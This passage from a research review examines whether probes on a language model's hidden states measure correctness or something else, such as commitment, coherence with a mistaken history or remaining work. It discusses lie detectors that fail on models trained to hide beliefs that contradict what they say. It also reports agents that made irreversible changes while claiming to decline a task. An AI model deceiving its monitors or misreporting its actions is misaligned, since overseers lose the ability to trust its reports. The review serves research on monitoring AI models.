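- In a separate prompt, the model saw the question and its answer, and rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" of being correct. This was the verbal confidence. The prompts had not yet mentioned abstaining.
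- In a third prompt, the model saw the question and answer again. It could commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain.

The models abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and question set. They always abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 committed to about 700 wrong answers and withheld about 160 right ones.

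Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence measure. One shows how well it ranks committed answers above withheld ones, and the other how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap for verbal confidence was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from +0.05 to +0.26. The gap for log-probability confidence was between −0.06 and +0.06 in six of the eight. The exceptions were Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA, at +0.14 and +0.10.

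The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Removing this language reduced abstention, but the pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in four models that reason before answering, where the gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

### Two explanations for the gap

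A positive gap doesn't prove that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence rating is below 70%, the rating predicts perfectly whether it abstains, with an AUROC of 1.0. If the same rating separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.6, the gap is 0.4.

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In both, the model commits when its rating is above a threshold:

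- Thresholded truth signal: rating = truth signal + noise
- Separate decision component: rating = truth signal + decision component, where the decision component is unrelated to correctness

Kumaran tested whether verbal confidence ratings contain only a truth signal and noise, or also a component tied to the decision. Log-probability confidence stood in for the truth signal because it predicted correctness better than the verbal ratings did. Kumaran used a linear regression to predict each verbal rating from the log-probability confidence and kept the residual, the part of the rating the regression couldn't predict. Kumaran argues that the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision if it is only noise, and should predict only the decision if it contains a decision component.

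| Model and questions | Gap, verbal | Gap, log-probability | Residual: AUROC for correctness | Residual: AUROC for decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.14 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.10 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | +0.02 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
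| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The residual predicted the decision in every row, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for predicting correctness was only 0.49. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a separate decision component. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result. On SimpleQA, difficulty was measured by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 attempts, and also removing its effect changed the remaining predictive power by less than two percentage points.

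The residual test depends on where the noise arises. Noise that enters only when the model writes its rating can't affect the decision. But in the first account, the model applies its threshold to the noisy rating, so an error that raises the rating also makes the model more likely to commit. The residual would then predict the decision even without a separate component.

Kumaran also treats the scores below 0.5 as evidence against the first account, because extra information about correctness should raise them. But the subtraction alone can produce such scores. If the two confidence measures share something unrelated to correctness, such as how familiar the answer's wording is, the regression can subtract more information about correctness than the verbal rating contained.

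The analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something that doesn't help identify correct answers. This could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right. A success probe that detects either would give high scores to confident mistakes.

### What the hidden states contain after an answer

Kumaran also trained two linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after the model answered each SimpleQA question, before the prompt that offered the choice. One probe predicted the later decision and reached an AUROC of 0.94 at the best layer. The other predicted whether the answer was correct and levelled off at about 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the model had seen the options, the scores were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared after that point.

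Gemma 4 always chose its most probable response, so its decision depended only on the question, the answer and a fixed prompt. The probe may therefore have detected properties of the question and answer that would later lead the model to abstain, rather than a decision the model had already made.

The directions of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the model represents commitment and correctness separately. But Gemma 4 abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so the two probes were trained on almost unrelated labels. Their directions would be expected to differ anyway.

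The same figures show that the correctness probe could not have been relying on commitment. A probe that perfectly detected whether the model commits would have an AUROC for correctness of only 0.5 + (0.169 − 0.141)/2 = 0.514, well below the correctness probe's 0.66. But detecting commitment would help a probe predict success on tasks where a model mostly stands by right answers and withholds wrong ones, and training could lead the probe to rely on it there.

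Kumaran next tested whether a direction associated with verbal confidence affects the decision. To compute the direction, Kumaran subtracted Gemma 4's average hidden state for its 100 lowest verbal ratings from the average for its 100 highest, then removed the component along the corresponding direction for log-probability confidence. Kumaran then steered the model, which means adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs, at the last token of the prompt that offered the choice. The test used 200 questions that had not helped to define the direction.

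Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence reduced it less, possibly because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. The part of the log-probability direction perpendicular to the verbal confidence direction also changed abstention, so verbal confidence isn't the only signal that can influence whether the model abstains.

### Confidence can change decisions without improving answers

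The earlier *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger steering effect in Gemma 3. The study derived its steering direction by comparing correct answers that the model strongly preferred to abstaining with correct answers that it barely preferred. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

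Steering made Gemma 3 answer more often, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The size of the increase in answering is less surprising because the direction Kumaran and colleagues built already included a preference for answering over abstaining.

The researchers also examined Gemma 3's hidden state after it had seen the question and options, just before it answered. Linear probes explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in log-probability confidence, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, any other information about correctness in the hidden state didn't help predict abstention.

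The low score shows that a hidden state can contain both a strong confidence signal and a weak correctness signal. It doesn't show that Gemma 3 had information about correctness and failed to use it. Log-probability confidence reached only 0.62 on these questions, so there may have been little such information to find.

Models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer and still use it badly. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, and it abstained more often as the threshold rose. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) instead varied the penalty for a wrong answer. Models mostly failed to turn their confidence into a good policy for abstaining, and answered too often when the penalty was high. These results are compatible because a model can abstain on the answers it rates lowest without abstaining more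 often as the penalty rises.

### Does a probe trained on outcomes follow commitment?

The steering results concern directions that researchers built from confidence, so they don't show that a probe trained on outcomes measures the same thing. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Tran trained a probe on whether a model's first answers to short factual questions were correct, then applied it unchanged to the model's answers after a follow-up message from the user.

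In one version, the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. The model repeated its wrong answer on 80 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. A probe that measures correctness would not be expected to score a wrong answer higher the second time. Across the follow-up messages, the score also rose when the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one and fell when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as expected of a correctness probe.

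Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, rather than whether the answer is true. Persistence isn't quite the same as commitment. When Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of its persistent errors, compared with 62% of the answers that stayed correct. The probe's score had therefore risen on answers that the model mostly declined to give when it could abstain. Repetition itself may have changed the hidden state, since the model could copy its earlier answer from the conversation.

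The result also depends on the model. It held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions the probe had not been trained on, and the Llama-3-8B results supported it after Tran cleaned up the answers, but it did not hold on new questions for four other models. This is some evidence that a probe trained on outcomes can give higher scores to mistakes a model repeats, but it does not show that such probes generally measure commitment.

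### From answering questions to running agents

Most agent runs don't include a choice between committing to an answer and abstaining. The closest equivalent is deciding to stop and submit. An agent that submits a patch is treating it as good enough, while one that keeps searching may have doubts. But agents also submit, or fail to submit, for reasons unrelated to confidence.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to research with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the agents recognised 97% to 100% of the results from a failing tool as useless. Yet after five such results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only one of 292 questions.

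The researchers also asked agents, in copies of the conversation, to estimate their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they continued. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering, but it answered at only 32 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions after five useless results, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point. When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models how many actions remained and that unanswered questions counted as wrong, they usually waited until the last action to answer. The timing of an answer can therefore depend more on the deadline than on the agent's confidence.

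Agents can also commit because they see more information, even if it is worthless. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), seven models made decisions about cryptocurrency events after seeing up to seven indicators. They committed in 0% of cases with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. In a related comparison, adding a panel of invented indicators raised commitment by 12.3 percentage points, while adding a real panel raised it by 13.2, though three models from one developer accounted for the effect.

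An agent's hidden states may also show when it has settled on a course of action. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 research questions and compared the hidden states of each question's runs at the same step. When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at the fourth step, the number of steps they took also varied less (correlation −0.35).

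This similarity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 on 21 to which it usually gave the same wrong answer. Linear probes trained to predict whether each run was correct scored only 0.34 to 0.56. The similarity may also have come from the text the agents retrieved. Overlap in that text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did, and the hidden states no longer predicted it after Mehta and Datta controlled for the overlap.

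Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked within individual decisions instead. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its written reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

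A probe could therefore detect a settled choice before it appears in the text. That choice may not be a good one, because across all the interruptions the preferred move was among the best available 76.7% of the time. Settling on a move also differs from being ready to submit a finished task, which may depend on many such moves.

### Testing the commitment reading on agents

In the calendar example, the score of a commitment probe should have started to rise when the agent settled on the display code, before it wrote the test. In another run, an agent that had edited the right file but was still checking alternatives should get a lower score.

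An experiment on agents could test this by adding the choice that ordinary runs lack:

- Run an agent many times on each task and pause each run just before it submits. Record the hidden state before mentioning any choice.
- Make a copy of the paused run and offer the agent a choice between submitting its work and handing the task to a person. In the original, submit the work and run the hidden tests.
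- Train a success probe on the test results from other tasks, without using the agent's choices.
- Within each task, compare failing runs that the agent would submit with passing runs that it would hand over. A probe that reads correctness should score the passing runs higher. A probe that reads commitment should score the failing ones higher.

The comparison needs many runs. If half of an agent's runs pass and it would hand over a tenth of the passing runs, ten runs of each of 100 tasks would produce only about 50 that pass and that it would hand over, and some tasks would have none.

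*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to record whether an agent proceeds with a task or declines it. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ by one change to the instructions, tools or environment that makes it wrong for the agent to proceed. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents made an irreversible change and then said they were declining the task, so an experiment should record what the agent does as well as what it says.

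A follow-up experiment could hold the work fixed and change only the agent's readiness to submit it. At the same paused point, researchers could add an instruction saying that a failed submission would have either serious consequences or none, then read the hidden state again. The patch, and therefore its correctness, would be the same in both versions. If the warning made the agent hand over more runs instead of submitting them, and also lowered the probe's score, the probe would be responding to something related to commitment. They would also need a neutral instruction of the same length as a control, because any added text can change the hidden state.

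## Coherence: steps that fit a mistaken history

A success probe measures coherence if its score depends on how well a step follows from the history, whether or not that history is right. Grounded correctness instead depends on whether the step actually moves the task forward, judged from outside the run.

Coherence also differs from readiness to commit. An agent that opens a second display file to look for the calendar bug is acting consistently with its diagnosis, but it isn't ready to submit anything. Coherence differs from task difficulty too, because difficulty stays constant from step to step.

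### How coherence and correctness come apart

The calendar agent blamed the display code for a bug in the code that converts times. Two possible diagnoses and two possible next steps give four cases:

| Diagnosis in the history | Next step | Fits the history | Moves the task forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion code (right) | Edit the conversion code | Yes | Yes |
| Conversion code (right) | Edit the display code | No | No |
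| Display code (wrong) | Edit the display code | Yes | No |
| Display code (wrong) | Edit the conversion code | No | Yes |

As long as the diagnosis is right, the step that fits the history also helps, so a coherence probe predicts correctness well. After the wrong diagnosis, editing the conversion code is a repair step (one that corrects an earlier error), and a coherence probe scores it low. How badly a repair fits depends on the rest of the history. If a failed test has just contradicted the diagnosis, looking elsewhere follows naturally.

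A coherence probe can have a respectable overall AUROC even if it fails after mistakes. Suppose 800 steps follow a correct history, and the 600 that fit it are right while the 200 that don't are wrong. Another 200 steps follow a history with an error; 150 continue the error and are wrong, and 50 repair it and are right. A probe that gives one high score to every step that fits its history, and one low score to the rest, has an AUROC of 1.0 after correct histories and 0 after mistaken ones. Across all 1,000 steps, it gives the high score to 600 of the 650 right steps and 150 of the 350 wrong ones, for an AUROC of about 0.75.

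### The same final step after two histories

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes for correct steps still work after an agent has made a mistake. Researchers had mostly tested such probes on histories without errors, but the team wanted to use a probe to reward individual steps during reinforcement learning, when agents make many mistakes.

The data came from two benchmarks of tool use, with 229 runs from GTA and 1,000 from ToolBench. For each run, GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier step to contain a plausible error: faulty reasoning, a wrong tool call, a misreading of a tool's output or reliance on outdated information. Everything else stayed the same, including the final step, which the probe had to judge. Any difference in a probe's performance between the original and altered runs must therefore come from the change to the history.

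Kim and colleagues ran the text through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained linear probes on the clean versions of 80% of the runs. They tested the probes on both versions of the remaining runs, 46 pairs from GTA and 200 from ToolBench. Three probes used hidden states. Another used attention, the weights that determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it processes a new one. For each attention head in the last layer, this probe received the largest weight, the spread of the weights, and the shares that went to the history and to the current step.

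The hidden-state probes had a much lower AUROC on contaminated histories than on clean ones. The attention probe scored lower than the hidden-state probes on clean histories, but its AUROC fell less when the history contained an error.

The drop alone doesn't show that hidden-state probes detect coherence. GPT-4o-mini changed one step but not the tool output that followed, so a rewritten tool call could appear before the result of the original call. Some contaminated histories therefore contradict themselves, and a probe might do badly on them just because they are unusual.

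In the paper's appendix, the hidden-state probes judged about 85% to 90% of final steps correctly on ToolBench when the error came immediately before, but only 60% to 68% when it was at least seven steps back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model settles into the mistaken account over the intervening steps. But those steps came from the original run and don't build on the error. A right final step should also clash most with an error immediately before it, so a coherence probe might be expected to do worst there. Only the longest runs can have an error seven steps back, and their final steps may be harder to judge for other reasons.

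### Wrong steps that fit and right steps that don't

Kim and colleagues also built a more direct test. According to the main text, every step in it follows a history that already contains an error. The wrong steps fluently continue that error, while the right steps contradict the history by repairing it. A probe that measures correctness should score the repairs higher, and one that measures coherence should score them lower.

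All three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, and the attention probe scored well above it. A probe that used both kinds of features scored near chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state probes track coherence, which they call belief-consistency, and that using such a probe as a reward would discourage an agent from correcting its mistakes.

The main text and the appendix describe this test differently, and the strength of the evidence depends on which description is accurate. In the appendix, the wrong steps follow clean histories and are merely unhelpful, such as a repeated search, while the repairs follow contaminated histories. With that design, a probe could perform below chance just by giving lower scores to any step after a contaminated history. The attention probe could likewise have performed well by detecting which histories GPT-4o-mini had altered. Only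 the main text's design compares wrong steps and repairs that follow histories in the same condition.

### Coherence or unfamiliar conditions

The probes may instead have failed because they had never seen contaminated histories in training. A probe that has lost its useful signal should score about 0.5, so a result at chance fits this explanation and a mixture of coherence and correctness equally well. A score clearly below chance is better evidence for coherence, because it means the probe ranks the steps in the wrong order, as a coherence probe would.

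But changed conditions can also occasionally push a probe's AUROC below 0.5, the level expected by chance. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary agent runs to detect wrong tool calls, then tested them on three models under three kinds of attack. Without an attack, the AUROC was between 0.621 and 0.699. Under attack, it was between 0.575 and 0.731 in eight of the nine model-attack combinations and 0.431 in the ninth.

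Bhandari and Lingthep don't know what caused the low score. With 309 steps, the score is at most about two standard errors below chance, and less if steps from the same task tend to have similar results. The probe read the hidden state before the agent wrote its tool call, so it wasn't measuring how well a finished call fitted the history.

A better experiment would use the same two steps after both histories, as in the table of calendar cases. The possible readings then make different predictions:

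- A correctness probe prefers the edit to the conversion code after either diagnosis.
- A coherence probe prefers whichever edit matches the diagnosis, so its preference reverses when the diagnosis changes.
- A probe that simply fails on mistaken histories distinguishes the edits less well after the wrong diagnosis, but has no consistent reason to prefer the edit to the display code.

Researchers could also train a new hidden-state probe on contaminated histories that include both repairs and continued errors. If the new probe ranked repairs above continued errors on new tasks, the hidden states would contain information about correctness that the original probe had not learned to use.

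### Correcting the score with attention

Kim and colleagues used the attention features to correct the hidden-state probe. Their system, also called PAIR, has two stages. The first is an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state of the step's last token, which gives the step a score, s₁. The second has the same form but takes s₁ together with a list of attention features, a, from every layer:

s₂ = σ(w₂·[a; s₁] + b₂)

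The brackets mean that s₁ is added to the end of the list. Kim and colleagues trained the second stage on both clean and contaminated histories while keeping the first fixed. According to the main text, the first stage learned only from clean histories, but the appendix describes mixed training data for both stages.

The second stage is meant to leave s₁ alone after a clean history and correct it after a contaminated one. The formula allows only part of this, because it gives s₁ the same weight after every history. The attention features can raise or lower the total, but they can't make the system ignore or reverse s₁ only after an error.

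On ToolBench, PAIR predicted whether a step was correct with an AUROC of 0.813. A probe using attention from every layer scored 0.777, and one using the last token's hidden state scored 0.765. On GTA, PAIR had almost no advantage. It scored 0.910 in a test of its attention features, while a probe on the hidden states of the last four layers scored 0.908.

PAIR also worked on kinds of error that were missing from the second stage's training data. Leaving out one of the four kinds lowered the AUROC on that kind by at most 0.025, and leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all four kinds under similar instructions, so the test doesn't show how well PAIR handles an agent's own mistakes.

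Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different rewards. The table gives the average success rate in percent. ToolBench answers could earn partial credit.

| Reward during training | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Hidden-state probe (last token) | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Attention probe (last layer) | 21.5 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge of each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
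| PAIR score alone | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| PAIR with momentum term | 24.9 | 45.0 |

The momentum term raises the reward for a step that scores above the average of the run's earlier steps and lowers it for one that scores below. Without this term, PAIR did slightly worse than the GPT-4o-mini judge on both benchmarks, so its lead over the judge depends on this term as well as the probe. PAIR takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 500 for the judge.

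If hidden-state probes give repairs low scores, using those scores to reward an agent should make training less effective. The GTA results fit this prediction, although the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. On ToolBench, the hidden-state reward did about as well as rewarding only the outcome, and the attention probe did worst. The benchmark scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, which makes every method look better than a checkpoint chosen in advance would.

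Every result in the paper comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ in larger models or other model families.

### Whether truth probes find truth

The coherence question continues an older dispute about probes that classify statements as true or false. Early critics suspected that these probes detected something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (*Truth-value judgment in language models*, 2024) recount that Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced two such methods in 2023 and found that the probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a probe might detect what people commonly believe.

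Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, defended the idea of a truth direction by separating truth from probability. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and the model's log-probability had a correlation of −0.63 across negated statements about cities and −0.89 across negated statements about translations from Spanish.

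Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to distinguish text with likely endings from text with unlikely ones. It did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where the true statements were improbable. Probes trained on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about translations in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. The probability of the text therefore can't fully explain what those probes detect.

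Marks and Tegmark also changed the hidden states directly. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations moved the model's judgement of false translations 85% of the way to its judgement of true ones. But adding the direction for likely text moved it 70% of the way, which they could not explain. They also acknowledged that their simple statements couldn't separate truth from common belief. Their probes read each statement on its own, with no history for it to fit.

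Schouten and colleagues added that history by placing other statements before the one the probe had to judge. One probe on Llama 2 7B assigned answers to science questions an average probability of being right of 0.50 without preceding statements, 0.92 after supporting statements and 0.10 after contradicting ones. A probe should respond to relevant information this way, but for probes trained without preceding statements, an unrelated statement or a string of random characters often changed the score as much as a relevant one. Training with preceding statements reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

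This sensitivity to irrelevant text is another reason not to attribute every change in a probe's score to coherence. Schouten and colleagues also found that the version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions was more likely than the other version they compared to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment. If agents built on such models do the same, an early misdiagnosis could affect how they represent later steps.

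Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a possible reason for the link between truth and context. They trained a small one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which helped it predict later text because the truth or falsity of one statement indicated what kind of statement would follow.

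The closest evidence for a coherence effect outside agent runs comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions about basic facts. Some training examples followed a prompt that made the model give opposite answers, so the probe couldn't rely only on the answer the model would choose. They then replayed scripted conversations in which the model appeared to claim it was conscious or to endorse the spiritual power of chakras.

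As each conversation progressed, the probe began to score false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones, but it still classified answers to unrelated factual questions correctly. A probe that had merely stopped working in long conversations would probably fail on both kinds of question, so this selective reversal is better evidence for a coherence effect than a general drop in accuracy would be.

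Lampinen and colleagues interpret the change as the model playing a role. Its accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, so the probe may have followed the answers the model would now give. Stories clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which suggests that larger models may be more susceptible.

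A similar effect could explain why the trivia probe in Tran's study gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model repeated. An answer fits a conversation better when the model has already given it.

More recent tests of lie detectors are also evidence against treating a truth probe as a general measure of what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters, such as conspiracy theorists, who reject established facts. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character.

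In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held these beliefs. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

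Marks and Tegmark's evidence still supports a truth direction for simple statements presented alone. The later work shows that what such a direction measures can change with the text around a statement, and a statement in an agent's run has a lot of text around it.

### A correct record of a mistaken world

An agent's history can also be coherent while its environment still contains an error. Developers often shorten or tidy a long history before the agent continues, or pass it to another agent. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tidied history shows a correction that nobody has made.

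The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right values with tools. In total, 319 runs were paused after the agent had saved a wrong value, and GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each. Continuations of the same run started with identical saved data and differed only in the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

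| History given to the new agent | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50.1% |
| The original error and an uninformative note | 50.6% |
| The original error and a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| A false record that the agent saved the correct value | 43.7% |

The new agent could have copied the correct value from the false record, yet it did worse than an agent that saw the original error, by 6.4 percentage points (95% interval: 4.0 to 8.9). It may have treated the entry as finished and not returned to it, but 4.1 of the 6.4 points came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for those. Besides being true, the truthful note also differs from the false record in that it appears to come from the user and indicates that work remains.

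These mismatches also occur when no one has edited the history. In 393 of the 1,074 source runs that the agent declared finished, the saved data included a wrong value that a tool had accurately confirmed as set.

In a second experiment, on AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues paused 65 runs right after an agent changed a database. They either kept the change or undid it, and separately made the tool's message report success or failure. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

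| Database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A success message lowered the success rate by 16.9 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present. The message's effect depended on the database in this way for six of eight models at the study's stricter statistical threshold. A false failure message could also cause harm. When the agent's change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of the runs with that message. But the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, so its wording may account for part of the difference.

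Pakhomov and colleagues didn't train probes, but their experiment shows a limit on what any probe could detect. When the message reported success, the new agent received the same text whether the change was present or missing, so its hidden states at that point would be the same. A probe would have to give both cases the same score, although the agents later succeeded in 48.8% of one group and 28.5% of the other. The hidden states can differ only after the agent takes an action whose result depends on the database, such as looking up the entry it is supposed to have saved.

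## Progress towards the goal

Difficulty, commitment and coherence can each lead a probe to give a high score to a run that is making no progress. A probe that measures progress would score a run by how much the agent's work so far has improved its chances of success. Such a probe should have given the calendar run a low score as soon as the agent settled on the display code.

### Measuring progress against a fresh start

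Researchers can measure an agent's chance of success at some point in a run by copying the run several times at that point, letting the agent continue from each copy and counting how many continuations succeed. Developers also use this success rate to train models that score an agent's individual steps. *AgentPRM* (2025), one such method, calls the rate "promise" and reserves "progress" for how successive steps depend on each other.

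A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has made progress. On an easy task, most continuations succeed even from the first token. Bulut therefore subtracts the success rate of fresh attempts that have the same total budget:

adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

The model has written t tokens and may write B more. p(t; B) is the share of continuations that succeed within those B tokens, and R(t + B) is the share of fresh attempts that succeed within t + B tokens. The advantage, p(t; B) − R(t + B), is positive if the existing work helps more than having its t tokens back for a fresh attempt would. If it is negative, the model would have done better to use all t + B tokens on a new attempt.

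Suppose the calendar agent has used 20,000 tokens by the time it edits the display code, and has 10,000 left. From this point, 2 out of 10 continuations fix the bug. Of fresh attempts with 30,000 tokens each, 9 out of 10 fix it. The advantage is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The table compares this run with two other invented runs that have used the same number of tokens.

| Run | p(t; B) | R(t + B) | Advantage |
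|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar bug, agent has edited the display code | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Calendar bug, agent has found the faulty conversion code | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Much harder bug, agent has found the cause | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

A difficulty probe would score both calendar runs above the run on the harder bug. The advantage ranks that run first, because its agent has improved its chances the most. When two runs of the same task have used the same number of tokens, R(t + B) is the same for both, so p(t; B) alone shows which has made more progress.

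This measurement is often impractical because, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, nobody can rewind a run to before the agent sent an email or deleted a file. The paper instead divides the probability that a model gives an action after reinforcement learning by the probability that a reference model gives it. It proves that the logarithm of this ratio recovers the action's advantage under an optimal policy. This score needs no repeated runs, but it is computed from the models' own probabilities, so it can't serve as an independent check on whether a probe measures progress.

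### What partial reasoning is worth

Bulut measured the advantage for two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from the MATH benchmark. For each of the 178 pairs of model and problem, which Bulut calls cells, the model wrote one solution of up to 16,384 tokens. Bulut cut the solution off at various points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled at least four continuations from each point, allowing each continuation 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. For comparison, each model also made four fresh attempts at each of four budgets, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

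The experiment tested "breakthroughs", points in a solution where the model's chance of success suddenly jumps. A jump can mean that the model has had an important insight or that the remaining work now fits the token budget for continuations. Ministral's solutions to the first set of problems seemed to contain several breakthroughs. But when Bulut raised the budget to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its solution.

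Bulut then looked for cells where the model could reach a solution by continuing partial work but not by starting fresh. To qualify, continuations had to succeed at least 75% of the time, with an advantage of at least 0.5, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 cells qualified, with an advantage of 0.75 after 896 tokens. Two others had a large enough advantage, but fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens also solved them. In 43 cells, continuations already succeeded from the first 16 tokens, so later reasoning could not have made the solution reachable.

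Partial work can save tokens even when the model could solve the problem without it. In 13 cells, Ministral's continuations succeeded reliably from the last cut in a long solution. Bulut could compare continuing with restarting exactly in nine of these, and continuing did better in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. An exact comparison in the other four required fresh attempts with 9,216 tokens. Compared with fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two and equally well in two. But fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens also reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cells. Bulut concludes that the partial work was mostly "compute compression", meaning it let the model reach the same success rate with fewer tokens.

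The nine wins don't show that partial solutions are usually valuable, because Bulut selected these cells for the high success rate of their continuations. The selection may also have inflated the advantage, since some of the continuations used to select the cells were also used to measure it. The models are small, and each cell has only one original solution. Even so, the experiment shows that a rising success rate can reflect how little work remains, and a probe trained to predict that rate could learn to estimate the remaining length.

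The effect of a larger token budget also depended on the model. In the largest set of problems, excluding those solved almost immediately, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma stayed at 10% to 12%. Ministral mostly needed more tokens, while Gemma seems to have lacked the ability to solve the problems, at least within this range of budgets.

### When earlier work helps or hurts an agent

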